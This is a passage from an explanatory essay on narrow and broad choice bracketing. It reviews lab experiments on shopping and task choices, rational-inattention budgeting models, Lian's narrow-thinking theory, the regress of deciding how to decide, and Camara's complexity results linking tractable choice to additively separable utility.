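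The link between what people said and what they did was also fairly weak. When there were several shortest routes, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The two measurements were minutes apart, which probably weakened the relationship. Still, the experiment is better evidence about where people think a route divides than about how much planning they save by dividing it.

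### When combining takes only addition

If people bracket narrowly to save effort, they should stop when bracketing broadly takes hardly any effort, as in Ellis and Freeman's experiments, where it took only addition.

One round of their shopping experiment had two parts. In the first, participants had 30 tokens to spend on fictitious apples and oranges, which cost 3 each. In the second they had another 24 tokens, and an apple cost 3 but an orange only 2. If this round counted, their pay in dollars would be

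(2/5) × (√apples + √oranges)²,

where the numbers of apples and oranges are totals over both parts. Nobody had to work out square roots, because everyone had a table that gave the pay for any total.

Considered separately, the best purchases are 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first part and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second. A narrow bracketer therefore ends up with 9 apples and 11 oranges, which pays $15.96. A broad bracketer buys 10 apples in the first part and 12 oranges in the second, which pays $17.56. The broad bracketer's basket contains more of both fruits, so it is clearly better even without consulting the payoff table.

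Of the 101 people in this experiment, Ellis and Freeman classified 68 as narrow bracketers and 27 as broad. Across their three experiments, they classified 74% of people as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as in between. Freeman put the loss from narrow bracketing at roughly 5–10% in Simon Fraser University's *To make better decisions, consider connections between choices* (2024).

A defender of the view that people bracket narrowly to save deliberation could point out that little was at stake. There are 11 sensible ways to spend the first budget and 13 to spend the second, so a narrow search takes 24 evaluations and an exhaustive joint search takes 143. The better basket pays $1.60 more, but only one round in five counted, so the expected gain was 32 cents. If each of the 119 extra evaluations took five seconds, the extra work would pay less than $2 an hour. By the break-even rule, most people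 would be right to skip the joint search.

But nobody had to search exhaustively. An apple costs as much as one orange in the first part and one and a half oranges in the second, so it makes sense to buy apples in the first part and oranges in the second. Ellis and Freeman compare this to the gains from specialisation in trade. Spotting the pattern takes one comparison of prices, and checking it takes two additions and a look at the pay table.

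A halfway method was also available that needs no extra evaluations. Someone who has already bought 5 apples and 5 oranges can look up the combined total for each possible second purchase, instead of the second purchase alone. The search still takes 24 evaluations, some of which involve a small addition. It leads to 2 apples and 9 oranges in the second part and pays $16.32. Ellis and Freeman found that only one of the 50 people who met the two parts in this order did this. Six of the 51 who met them in the reverse order made the corresponding choice, although there it would have gained them only about 4 cents. An agent trying to limit its evaluations would have had no reason to pass up the extra 36 cents.

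Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, since 91% of purchases in the one-part rounds earned the maximum. People also understood how the parts combined. Before they began, everyone had to calculate the pay for a two-part round in a quiz, and the experimenters checked each person's answers and explained any mistakes.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation that people bracket narrowly because considering choices jointly takes effort. Broad bracketing was more common in the shopping experiment (about 27%) than when people divided money between two strangers (10%) or invested it (2%). Only the shopping experiment had a correct answer, which may have made joint choice easier. But when Ellis and Freeman repeated it online with a calculator in place of the pay table, the share of broad bracketers fell to 11%. The share of narrow bracketers was also similar in all three original experiments.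 Ellis and Freeman could not tell whether the difficulty of the task, its familiar setting or the existence of a right answer made the difference.

The calculator also provided a rough measure of effort. Broad bracketers made 10.4 calculations on average and narrow bracketers made 12.2, so narrow bracketing did not obviously save work. This evidence is weak, because only five people in the online version bracketed broadly, and their median was higher, at 12 calculations against 8 for narrow bracketers.

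### Could a habit of narrow bracketing pay?

Ellis and Freeman's shoppers, like Fallucchi and Kaufmann's workers, may have been following a habit that saves effort overall but fails in easy cases. This defence is logically sound. Suppose an agent faces many pairs of decisions, and deciding separately loses £5 in 1% of them. Thinking a pair through together costs 50p. Always deciding separately then loses an average of 5p per pair, while always deciding together costs 50p. The habit is ten times cheaper, even though in one case in a hundred it loses £5 to save 50p. Seeing the agent lose £5 in such a case would not show that its policy was bad.

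There is another policy to consider, though. The agent could glance at each pair and think further only if the two decisions seem to interact. Let p be the share of pairs where deciding separately does harm, L the average loss in those pairs, d the cost of thinking a pair through and e the cost of a glance. If glances never mislead, this policy costs e + pd per pair, while the habit costs pL. The habit is better only if

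e > p(L − d).

With the figures above, a glance would have to cost more than 4.5p for skipping it to be worthwhile. The defence therefore requires interactions to be expensive to notice as well as rare.

The connections between decisions were about as easy to notice as they could be in these experiments. Fallucchi and Kaufmann displayed the compulsory tasks prominently at the top of the page where workers made their choice. Ellis and Freeman's quiz had already made participants add the two parts together. A habit of considering choices separately would have avoided the loss if it had even a crude exception, such as combining any two choices that somebody has just said will be added up.

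Ellis and Freeman tested whether people bracket narrowly because they don't look at both parts of a decision. In an online version of their investment experiment, they showed some participants the two parts on separate tabs and told half of them to examine both before buying anything. The instruction led more people to open both tabs before settling their choices, but it had no significant effect on how they chose. Of the 28 people who had looked at both parts in both of the two-part rounds, 21 were narrow bracketers, compared with 61 of the 74 who had not.

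In the online shopping experiment, 16 people used the calculator at least once to work out the pay for a basket they could get only by combining the two parts. Nine of them were narrow bracketers and three were broad. The nine may have done the extra thinking and then not used it, but some may only have been checking what they would earn, since one such basket, 9 apples and 11 oranges, is exactly what a narrow bracketer ends up with.

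The remaining case, a habit of evaluating each choice alone even when the other is in view, is harder to justify as a way to save effort. Someone who has seen both parts and knows that they add up has already done the work of noticing, and only has to think the pair through. In the shopping round, that took one comparison of prices for those who knew to make it. Not knowing which comparison to make is a different problem from lacking time, and more time would not necessarily solve it.

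Practice might lead people to bracket more broadly. In the paper version of the shopping experiment, 51 people came closer to the broadly bracketed answer in their second two-part round than in their first, while 36 moved further away. Ellis and Freeman call the improvement relatively small, but two rounds are not much practice, and participants did not find out which round would be paid until the end.

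In a follow-up, Fallucchi and Kaufmann changed the wording instead, telling some workers that the extra tasks would come after the 15 compulsory ones. In one setting, these workers wanted $2.96 on average to take on the extra tasks, compared with $2.70 for workers who saw the original wording. Broad bracketing predicts a difference in this direction, because later tasks are more tiresome, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. If the effect is real, a one-word change led workers to partly account for the compulsory tasks, which they had failed to do even though it only required adding 15 and 15.

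The habit could still be the best policy for people who seldom meet interactions as obvious as these and so never had reason to learn an exception. That depends on p and L in ordinary life, which neither set of experiments was designed to measure. Counting harmful pairs would not be enough to find out, because in the firm with 1,001 projects every pair would look harmless. An agent that checked the projects one pair at a time would keep deciding separately and lose 4.5 on each project.

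## Which interactions an agent ignores when attention is costly

An agent that cannot examine every interaction must choose which ones to examine. Economists have studied this choice for agents that know how their decisions interact in general but not the latest facts, such as how good this month's films are. Learning each fact or working out what it implies takes effort. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) shows that such an agent will often give itself fixed budgets, even though its purchases affect each other and it could move money between budgets.

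### One thing to look at

Kőszegi and Matějka's simplest example has two goods. Suppose a consumer buys y₁ cinema tickets and y₂ theatre tickets at a price of 1 each, and wants to maximise

(a + x₁)y₁ + (a + x₂)y₂ − y₁²/2 − y₂²/2 − θy₁y₂ − (y₁ + y₂).

Here a is the consumer's usual taste for either kind of ticket, and x₁ and x₂ are this month's independent departures from it, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared terms make each extra ticket of the same kind worth less than the last, and the final term is the money spent. The interaction term is θy₁y₂. If θ is positive, the goods are substitutes, so a trip to the cinema makes a trip to the theatre less valuable. If θ is negative, they are complements, and each makes the other more valuable.

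Before buying, the consumer can learn exactly one of four things: x₁, x₂, the relative taste D = x₁ − x₂, or the total taste T = x₁ + x₂. To find out which is best, it helps to describe the purchases in the same way, by their total Y = y₁ + y₂ and their difference Z = y₁ − y₂. The objective then becomes

[(a − 1 + T/2)Y − (1 + θ)Y²/4] + [DZ/2 − (1 − θ)Z²/4].

No term contains both Y and Z, so the interaction has vanished. The consumer can decide how many tickets to buy and how to divide them as two separate questions, and lose nothing by it. The best choices are

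Y = (2(a − 1) + T)/(1 + θ) and Z = D/(1 − θ).

A consumer who does not know T or D uses its average, which is zero.

Learning D raises the expected payoff by 1/(2(1 − θ)), and learning T raises it by 1/(2(1 + θ)), so learning D is worth more when the goods are substitutes. If the two kinds of ticket are much alike, the consumer loses little by swapping one for the other and can respond strongly to news about which is better. News that both are good is less useful, because each extra outing of either kind makes the others less valuable.

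With θ = 0.5, knowing relative taste is worth 1 and knowing total taste is worth 0.33, so the first captures 75% of the value of knowing both. Learning x₁ alone removes half the uncertainty about each, so it captures 50%.

A consumer who looks only at relative taste learns nothing about the total, so Y never changes. This fixed total is a budget, and it exists only because the total isn't worth thinking about. If a is 7, the consumer buys eight tickets every month, normally four for the cinema and four for the theatre. If x₁ rises to 1, the split becomes five for the cinema and three for the theatre. If films and plays both improve by 1, the consumer still buys four of each, although a fully informed one would buy about 4.67 of each.

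The budget reduces expected payoff far less than narrow bracketing does, though the two may look alike. A narrow bracketer would buy 6 + x₁ cinema tickets and 6 + x₂ theatre tickets. The table compares expected payoffs when θ = 0.5 and a = 7.

| Consumer | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Knows both tastes, brackets narrowly | 19.00 |
| Knows neither taste | 24.00 |
| Knows total taste | 24.33 |
| Knows one good's taste | 24.67 |
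| Knows relative taste (the budget) | 25.00 |
| Knows both tastes, brackets broadly | 25.33 |

The narrow bracketer has perfect information but still does worse than someone with no information, because it buys about twelve tickets when eight would be best. The consumer with a budget has already allowed for the average effect of each good on the other. It overlooks how this month's news should change the total, but loses only 0.33 as a result.

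### Fixing the mix instead

The result reverses when the goods are complements. With θ = −0.5, knowing total taste gives the consumer 75% of the value of full information, so the consumer attends to that. The consumer then has no reason to favour either good and always buys equal amounts of both, though the total varies. Kőszegi and Matějka give the example of a car buyer who decides between an economy and a luxury model without thinking separately about the engine, the seats and the sound system.

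Kőszegi and Matějka use the same argument to explain why many savers divide their pension contributions equally among whatever funds the employer offers. Funds that do well at different times are complements, since holding both reduces risk. The evidence for this habit is mixed. Huberman and Jiang, whom they cite, found a similar pattern in plans with up to ten funds but not in plans with more.

Another of their examples shows that making several decisions at once can have a disadvantage. In a study by Simonson, students chose snacks for three different classes. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, but only 9% did when they chose at the start of each class. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that the later choices may have been closer to what the students wanted, because by then they knew what they felt like eating. Broad bracketing can never do worse than narrow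 bracketing with the same information, but choosing everything at once often means choosing early, with less information.

The best thing to look at also depends on the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂. The formulas above imply that it is relative taste when θ is greater than ρ, and total taste when θ is smaller. An agent may therefore not set a shared budget for two close substitutes if they tend to be attractive at the same time. Uncertainty about the value of money has the same effect as a positive correlation, because it makes both purchases more or less worthwhile together. Someone who has no idea how much they need to save should think about the total first.

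The example assumes that the consumer can learn the difference between two tastes as easily as either taste alone. This is doubtful, because comparing films with plays would normally require thinking about both. If learning the difference takes two observations, someone who has made them knows both tastes and has no reason to keep a fixed budget. Kőszegi and Matějka concede that complete freedom to choose what to observe is unrealistic, but reply that the ways of thinking that turn out best are natural ones. That is plausible for a choice between two evenings out, because people often know which they would prefer without knowing how much they would enjoy either.

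### When attention gets cheaper

The general version of the model allows any number of goods and any amount of attention to each consideration. It uses the economist Christopher Sims's rational inattention approach, in which getting information lowers an agent's utility in proportion to how much uncertainty the information removes. Kőszegi and Matějka first find the combinations of tastes that split the problem into separate parts, as T and D did for two goods. These combinations are the considerations the agent can think about.

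Suppose that each unit of remaining variance in a consideration costs the agent K in worse choices, and that the variance is σ² before any thought. Reducing it to v costs (λ/2) × ln(σ²/v), where λ is the price of attention. The agent picks v to minimise

Kv + (λ/2) × ln(σ²/v),

which gives v = λ/(2K). If that is more than σ², the agent does not think about the matter at all. It therefore ignores every consideration for which λ is at least 2Kσ², a version of the break-even rule for widening a search. Engineers call this method water-filling, and use it to divide a transmitter's power among channels, starting with the best.

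One of Kőszegi and Matějka's examples has four goods in two categories, say cinema and theatre tickets in one and shirts and shoes in the other. Goods in the same category are closer substitutes (an interaction of 1/2) than goods in different categories (1/4), and each taste has a variance of 1. The table shows the average response of purchases to news, as a share of a fully informed agent's response.

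| Price of attention | Split within each category | Split between categories | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the price of attention falls, the agent's brackets widen one level at a time. At a price of 1, it buys the same things every month. Between 0.5 and 1, it compares films with plays and shirts with shoes, but keeps fixed budgets for entertainment and clothes. Below 0.5, it also moves money between the two categories. Its total spending stays the same until the price falls below 0.25.

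The model also explains why an agent can respond fully to some changes and ignore others. If everyone knows that theatre prices will be higher from now on, the agent adjusts all its spending just as a fully informed agent would, because learning about the change takes no attention. The budget applies only to changes that the agent must think about to notice.

The same ranking suggests that the firm with 1,001 projects should have set its total effort once, at 91, and used its attention to divide that total among the projects. Suppose the value of effort on each project also varies at random, with a variance of 1. There are then 1,000 independent comparisons between projects, each worth about 0.5, whereas news about the projects' combined value is worth only about 0.05. Fixing the total at 91, instead of the 1,001 that the narrow bracketer put in, would have avoided nearly all of its loss.

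To find that number, though, the firm would have to know how strongly its projects interact. Agents in this model know every interaction from the start and are ignorant only of the news. The model is therefore better at explaining why people keep budgets than why they overlook an interaction.

Kőszegi and Matějka find support for their theory in the many households that divide their spending by purpose, some of which used to keep the money in separate envelopes or tin cans. But they also mention people who count a restaurant meal as food or entertainment depending on which budget has more left, and their model cannot explain this. The cost of attention may also differ from what they assume. In an experiment they cite, by Dean and Neligh, people behaved as though each further reduction in uncertainty was more costly than the last. Kőszegi and Matějka expect their logic to hold under a different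 cost formula, but say the model would then be hard or impossible to solve.

### Selves that do not share what they know

In the model above, whatever the consumer learns about films is also available when it buys theatre tickets. *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (Lian, 2020) drops this assumption. Lian's narrow thinker makes at least two decisions that each use some information the other lacks. For instance, a shopper buying food knows the price of food but has only a vague idea of the price of petrol, and at the petrol station it is the other way round. Forgetting could cause this, or a tendency to recall only what seems relevant at the moment.

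Lian models a person as several selves, one for each decision, who all want the same thing but cannot tell each other what they know. Each self makes the best choice it can, given its own information and the rules the others follow. This is a game of incomplete information with a common payoff, and Lian proves that its equilibrium is also the best plan available to the whole person as long as the information stays divided.

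Suppose one self buys tea and another buys coffee, which are substitutes, and the price of tea goes up. The tea self buys less. If the coffee self knew the price, it would buy more coffee. The person would then have less use for tea, so the tea self would cut back further. But the coffee self has only a rough idea of the price of tea, so it reacts weakly. The tea self expects this and cuts back less than it would if the two could talk. Each self responds less to the other because it knows the other is badly informed.

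Lian's *Appendix* (2020) gives formulas for the size of the effect. Let ψ be the percentage fall in tea purchases when the price of tea rises by 1% and coffee purchases stay the same. Let γ be the percentage by which each self changes its purchases when it expects the other's to rise by 1%, and let q be the share of a change in the price of tea that the coffee self picks up on average. If the two goods are symmetric, a 1% rise changes tea purchases by

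−ψ/(1 − qγ²)

per cent and coffee purchases by

−ψqγ/(1 − qγ²)

per cent. With ψ = 1 and γ = −0.5, the results are as follows.

| What the coffee self picks up | Change in tea | Change in coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (q = 1) | −1.33% | +0.67% |
| Half (q = 0.5) | −1.14% | +0.29% |
| Nothing (q = 0) | −1.00% | 0 |

In the last row, the person responds to the price as a narrow bracketer would, and the values in between form a continuous range. Lian's theory thus produces partial narrow bracketing while avoiding Zhang's objection that mixing narrow and broad evaluation makes the agent carry out both.

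Poor coordination can also make people react too much. Suppose food and other goods are connected only because they draw on the same income, and demand for food is not very sensitive to its price. When the price of food rises, a coordinated shopper spends a little less on everything else to keep buying nearly as much food. The selves making a narrow thinker's other spending decisions do not cut back enough, so food purchases fall further. In Lian's rough calibration, these other selves perceive 25% of the price change, a figure based on how much people remember after five days. A 10% price rise that would reduce a coordinated shopper's food purchases by 1% then reduces the narrow thinker's by about 3% or more. In general, a narrow thinker underreacts when the other decisions would have reinforced its response and overreacts when they would have offset it.

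In the main model, Lian assumes that the selves have different information. In an extension, the person chooses what each self will know, and informing each self takes separate effort. The tea self is then better informed about the price of tea than the coffee self, because that price matters more directly to its choice. Under some further conditions, each self learns less about the other's price if that price rarely changes or if thinking takes a lot of effort. The person can therefore choose to divide information this way, but Lian still assumes that one self cannot pass on what it has learned without further effort. If it could, the person would only need to learn each fact once.

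Some of the evidence fits the theory. It predicts that people will coordinate their decisions poorly in response to brief changes but well in response to lasting ones, because each self is right on average about what the others do. Lian notes that taxi drivers and other workers respond only slightly to a good day's pay, while studies by Fehr and Goette and by Angrist, Caldwell and Hall found larger responses when the difference in pay lasted longer. The theory also implies that people should bracket more broadly when they make several decisions at once, and Lian cites an experiment by Redelmeier and Tversky in which people were more willing to gamble when they considered several gambles together.

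But the theory doesn't easily explain experiments that put all the information on one page. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, both selves have all the information, so Lian's theory predicts that they would choose the best combination. Lian acknowledges that people sometimes bracket narrowly even then, and suggests that they may still be in a different state of mind for each decision, or that narrow bracketing has other causes too. The second explanation looks more likely because most of Ellis and Freeman's online investors kept bracketing narrowly after looking at both parts.

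### Deciding how to decide

Both theories assume that the agent handles its limitations in the best possible way. Kőszegi and Matějka's consumer cannot keep track of its own tastes, but it can work out the best thing to look at. This would be especially odd if attention stands for the effort of calculating, as Kőszegi and Matějka say it may, because finding the best use of attention is itself a calculation, and the model does not count the effort it takes.

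*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) describes an infinite regress in deciding how much to think. Let P be an ordinary decision, such as how many tickets to buy. Let F(P) be the same decision with the cost of deliberating included, so that the agent must also choose how much to think about P. Solving F(P) takes thought too, which creates a third problem, F(F(P)), of how much to think about F(P), and so on. Savage had noticed this in 1954 and suspected that treating calculation as a further choice would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

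Like Russell and Subramanian, Conlisk thinks that F(P) will often be harder than P, and asks why an agent that cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P). In *Cognitive Economics*, Miles Kimball calls deciding how long to deliberate "almost always a strictly harder decision" than the original one. This is convincing if the agent needs the exact answer, but a chess player can allow two minutes for a move without working out what a third would be worth, and may lose little by it. The extra difficulty is also modest in Kőszegi and Matějka's model, where finding the best purchases for n goods and finding the considerations worth attending to both take on the order of n³ steps.

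Kőszegi and Matějka reply that people find good budgets by trial and error and keep the ones that work, so nobody has to solve F(P). Conlisk thinks this can happen, but only under delicate conditions. The agent must keep meeting problems that are hard enough to need deliberation, the right amount of deliberation must be the same each time, and the agent must settle on that amount. Learning also needs feedback, and an agent that ignores an interaction may never find out how much it lost by doing so.

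Evolution or competition might select good rules even if nobody learns them, but the pressure can be weak. Conlisk disputes the common argument among economists that people with exploitable habits would lose all their money to anyone who noticed, because such people can keep both the habits and the money by slamming the door and hanging up the phone. Such selection removes rules that are ruinous in ordinary life, but a rule that loses ten pence now and then could last indefinitely.

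Another reply is to judge the agent's policy instead of its individual decisions, as Russell and Subramanian do with bounded optimality. An agent can have the best available policy without knowing that it does, so it avoids the regress. This defines rational behaviour but doesn't explain how anybody finds the best policy, and a designer who searches for it on the agent's behalf must also decide when to stop.

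Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects to a stronger version of this reply, which counts any action as rational if it results from a rational way of deliberating. Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. Accepting quick answers unchecked may be an excellent policy overall, since checking every one would take too long, but it will let some errors through. Thorstad objects that if the policy is rational, the stronger version has to count the wrong answer as rational too.

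Another response is to accept the regress. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, continues the sequence beyond every finite level and shows that it leads to a model of everything the agent believes it could do, including every way of thinking further. In that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so an economist can assume an optimal decision procedure without contradicting the assumption that the agent's reasoning is limited. But that option may be far from the best one. Thorstad adds that problems with infinitely many layers look less and less like the problems a limited agent faces.

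In practice, most people stop the regress at some point. Conlisk recommends that economists study only P and F(P), because the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. This is advice for building models, and it doesn't give an agent a reason to stop at the same place. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the real question to be what would make it rational to stop at some finite point.

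Part of the answer is that deliberation can add only a limited amount. In the ticket example, knowing both tastes perfectly adds 1.33 to what the consumer would get without thinking. If every level of deliberation subtracts at least 0.1, fourteen levels would subtract more than they could add, and the consumer would do better to buy four of each without thinking. Setting this limit requires only a rough idea of the stakes and of the least a level could subtract, both of which are much easier to estimate than the value of thinking further. The limit rules out an endless regress, but the consumer must still choose among thirteen levels by habit or guesswork.

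## Why exact joint optimisation is out of reach

The consumers in Kőszegi and Matějka's model lose money because they lack information. But an agent can know its own preferences, every option and every probability, and still be unable to find the best combination in a reasonable time. Computational complexity theory studies which problems are hard in this way. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara uses it to show that, among agents that treat all their decisions alike, only those whose decisions don't interact can always find the best combination. These agents would do just as well by bracketing narrowly.

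### The model

An earlier paper by Camara, *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (2020), introduces the problem with the example of an insurance company. Each of n clients offers the company a contract, and it can accept any set of them, so there is no budget to divide. How much each contract earns or loses depends on something uncertain that affects many of them at once, such as how bad next summer's wildfires are. Because the company is risk-averse and cares about its total income, the value of each contract depends on which others it holds.

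In the general model, an outcome is a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each decision. The company's outcome would be its income from each client. Camara calls a menu a product menu if the agent picks one gamble for each number and no pick restricts the others. Narrow bracketing always gives a feasible result on such menus, which is why experiments on bracketing tend to use them. The agent must be able to choose from every product menu, and also between any two complete lotteries over outcomes.

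Camara treats the agent as an algorithm. Formally it is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program an ordinary computer can. It receives a description of a menu and returns a choice. Camara then sets two requirements:

- The agent is rational if there is some continuous utility function whose expected value it maximises on every menu.
- The agent is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description.

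If the time grows with the cube of the length, for example, a description twice as long takes eight times as long to process. The time needed to list every combination grows much faster. With 100 clients and ten wildfire scenarios, the insurer's menu contains 2,000 payments, counting those for rejected contracts. But there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of contracts, and each new client doubles that number while adding only 20 payments to the description.

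Polynomial time is a lenient limit. An algorithm whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the input's length counts as tractable, even though it would be useless in practice. Camara also assumes that menus are described plainly, so the theorems don't rely on descriptions that make options hard to value. For example, a holding company could make its shares very hard to value by promising high profits only if a lorry can visit a long list of cities within a certain distance.

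People are not Turing machines, but *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) argues that its results require only that people cannot quickly solve the problems that computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve quickly. If someone could reliably make the choices that the theorems rule out, others could use those choices to solve these problems.

### Easy to check, hard to find

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, the insurer might ask whether any set of contracts gives it an expected utility above some target. It can check a proposed set by adding up the payments in each of the ten scenarios, but finding a set that exceeds the target may be much harder.

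Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a quick way of translating a known NP-hard problem into the new one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then also give a fast way to solve the old one.

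Camara's reductions start from MAX 2-SAT, a problem with a set of variables that can each be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a is true or b is false". Each clause has two conditions and holds if at least one of them does. The task is to choose values that make as many clauses as possible hold. It is easy to check whether all the clauses can hold together, but when they can't, finding the largest number that can is NP-hard, as Garey and colleagues proved in 1976.

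### Theorem 1

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric agents, which don't care which decision a payment comes from. An investor is likely to be symmetric, since a pound from one share is as good as a pound from another. Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, a symmetric agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable. Such an agent makes the same choices as a narrow bracketer. Camara also proves a partial converse, that on product menus an agent with an additively separable utility function is tractable if it can compute that function quickly.

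If an agent cares only about its total income, and its utility is additively separable (a sum of one term per income source), then it must be risk-neutral. Separability means that an extra pound from one source adds the same utility however much the other sources pay. Since only the total matters to the agent, an extra pound must add the same utility at every level of total income. Its utility is therefore linear in total income, which makes it risk-neutral.

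This rules out CARA agents too, unless they are risk-neutral. A CARA agent can safely bracket narrowly when its gambles are independent, but Camara's gambles can be correlated, like insurance contracts that all depend on the same wildfires. Menus with many independent gambles play little part in the theorem because of how Camara describes gambles. Each description divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals and lists what the gamble pays if a single random number falls in each one. Thirty independent coin flips would need about a billion intervals, and with a description that long, even an exhaustive search could count as tractable.

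A risk-averse agent that cares about total income can be rational and tractable in Camara's sense only if it maximises the wrong function. Suppose its true utility is the square root of its total income, but in each decision it maximises the expected square root of that decision's payoff. It then behaves as though its utility were √x₁ + √x₂ + …, which is additively separable. If it applied that function to a choice between £50 from each of two sources and £101 from one, it would take the smaller total, £100. Ke and Zhang point out that the bracketing agents in their model never do this, because they always prefer the larger of two sure totals. The theorem therefore shows that a tractable agent whose choices fit some utility function exactly must act as though its decisions did not interact, but not that narrow bracketing serves the agent's goals.

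### How choosing gambles can solve a logic problem

Camara illustrates the proof with an agent whose utility is the largest number on its list. This could be someone who receives several kinds of fruit but can eat only one piece before the rest spoils. A second piece adds nothing, so this person wants gambles that yield fruit in different circumstances.

A MAX 2-SAT problem with three variables (a, b and c) and four clauses can be turned into a menu. Each clause gets an equal slice of probability, here 25%, and each variable becomes a choice between two tickets, one for "true" and one for "false". A ticket gives one piece of fruit in every slice whose clause it makes true, and nothing in the others.

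| Slice | Clause | Tickets that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is false or b is false | a-false, b-false |
| 2 | a is true or b is true | a-true, b-true |
| 3 | a is true or c is true | a-true, c-true |
| 4 | b is true or c is false | b-true, c-false |

The agent gets a utility of 1 in any slice where at least one of its tickets pays, which happens exactly when that slice's clause holds. Its expected utility is therefore the share of clauses that hold, so the best set of tickets gives the variable values that satisfy the most clauses.

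A narrow bracketer compares the two tickets for each variable without considering the other variables. It takes a-true and b-true, since each gives fruit in two slices and its alternative gives fruit in one. It has no preference about c, and either ticket leaves it with fruit in three of the four slices. Taking a-true, b-false and c-false would have given it fruit in all four.

With three variables, anyone can find the best combination by trying all eight. But the same method turns a MAX 2-SAT problem of any size into a menu about as long as the problem. An agent that always found the best tickets in polynomial time could therefore solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

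To prove Theorem 1, Camara had to find a reduction for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable. The fruit tickets don't work for an agent whose utility is the square of its total, for instance. That agent gets 4 from a slice in which both conditions hold but only 1 from a slice in which one does, so it would rather satisfy one clause twice over than two clauses once each. Camara's solution is to cut each slice into three equal parts:

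- In the first part, a ticket pays √(2/3), or about 0.82, if it makes one of the clause's conditions true.
- In the second part, a ticket pays 1 if it makes the first condition false or the second one true.
- In the third part, a ticket pays 1 if it makes the first condition true or the second one false.

The agent's utility then depends on the clause as follows.

| Conditions that hold | Utility in the first part | Utility in the other two parts | Average |
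|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.67 | 1 and 1 | 1.56 |
| One | 0.67 | 4 and 0, in either order | 1.56 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 |

A clause that holds is now worth the same whether one or both of its conditions are true, so the agent again maximises the number of clauses that hold.

The general proof relies on a simple test. If a symmetric utility function is not additively separable, there are two amounts, a and b, for which

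u(a, a) + u(b, b) ≠ u(a, b) + u(b, a)

when the other numbers on the list stay fixed. If utility is the square root of the total, for example, the amounts 0 and 1 give 1.41 on the left and 2 on the right. Camara shows that any such difference is enough to build a reduction, either from MAX 2-SAT or from the equally hard problem of making as few clauses as possible hold.

### When only some decisions interact

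Most agents are not symmetric. A shopper may care how much milk goes with the cereal but see no connection between cereal and napkins. To cover such agents, Camara draws a graph with a point for each decision and a line between each pair that interacts. Two decisions do not interact if, once all the other choices are fixed, utility is the sum of a term that depends only on the first and a term that depends only on the second.

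An agent can sometimes find the best combination of choices even when all its decisions affect one another indirectly. In one of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat. The values below are invented, and those for the purchases are net of price.

| | Sunny city | Cold city |
|---|---|---|
| Living there | 100 | 80 |
| Sunscreen | +30 | −5 |
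| Coat | −20 | +60 |
| Best plan | 130, with sunscreen only | 140, with a coat only |

The person first works out what to buy in each city, deciding on sunscreen and coats separately, and then compares the cities. The best plan is to live in the cold city with a coat. If the shops ran out of coats, the cold city would be worth only 80, so the person would move to the sunny city and buy sunscreen. The supply of coats therefore affects whether the person wants sunscreen, although the two purchases don't interact directly. With twenty such products, this method takes 40 evaluations, one for each product in each city, whereas checking every complete plan would take about two million.

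Camara calls the general method dynamic bracketing. The agent goes through its decisions in some order. For each one, it finds and stores the best option for every combination of later choices that affect it. It can then drop that decision from the problem, because the stored answers give the right option whatever it chooses later. The bracket at each step contains the current decision and the later ones that its answer depends on. If each decision has two options, a bracket of b decisions has 2^b combinations. The running time therefore stays polynomial in n, the number of decisions, if the largest bracket grows no faster than log n. That allows brackets of about ten decisions when n is a thousand and about twenty when n is a million.

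Camara measures how densely decisions interact by the graph's Hadwiger number. This is the largest number of separate clusters that can be formed from some or all of the points, so that the points in each cluster are connected to each other and every two clusters have at least one line between them. For the person choosing a city, it is 2, however many products there are. If a shopper considers cereal, milk and jam together and all other groceries in smaller groups, it is 3. If every decision interacts with every other, it is n.

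According to Theorem 2, a rational and tractable agent must have a utility function whose Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A symmetric agent's graph has either no lines or all of them, so this bound again requires additive separability. Theorem 3 is the converse for product menus. If the Hadwiger number grows that slowly and the agent can compute its utility quickly, dynamic bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time. In both theorems, Camara lets the agent use "advice", a stored text of limited length that may depend on the size of the problem but not on its details. This could represent what evolution or earlier preparation has given the agent.

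### A problem with Theorem 3

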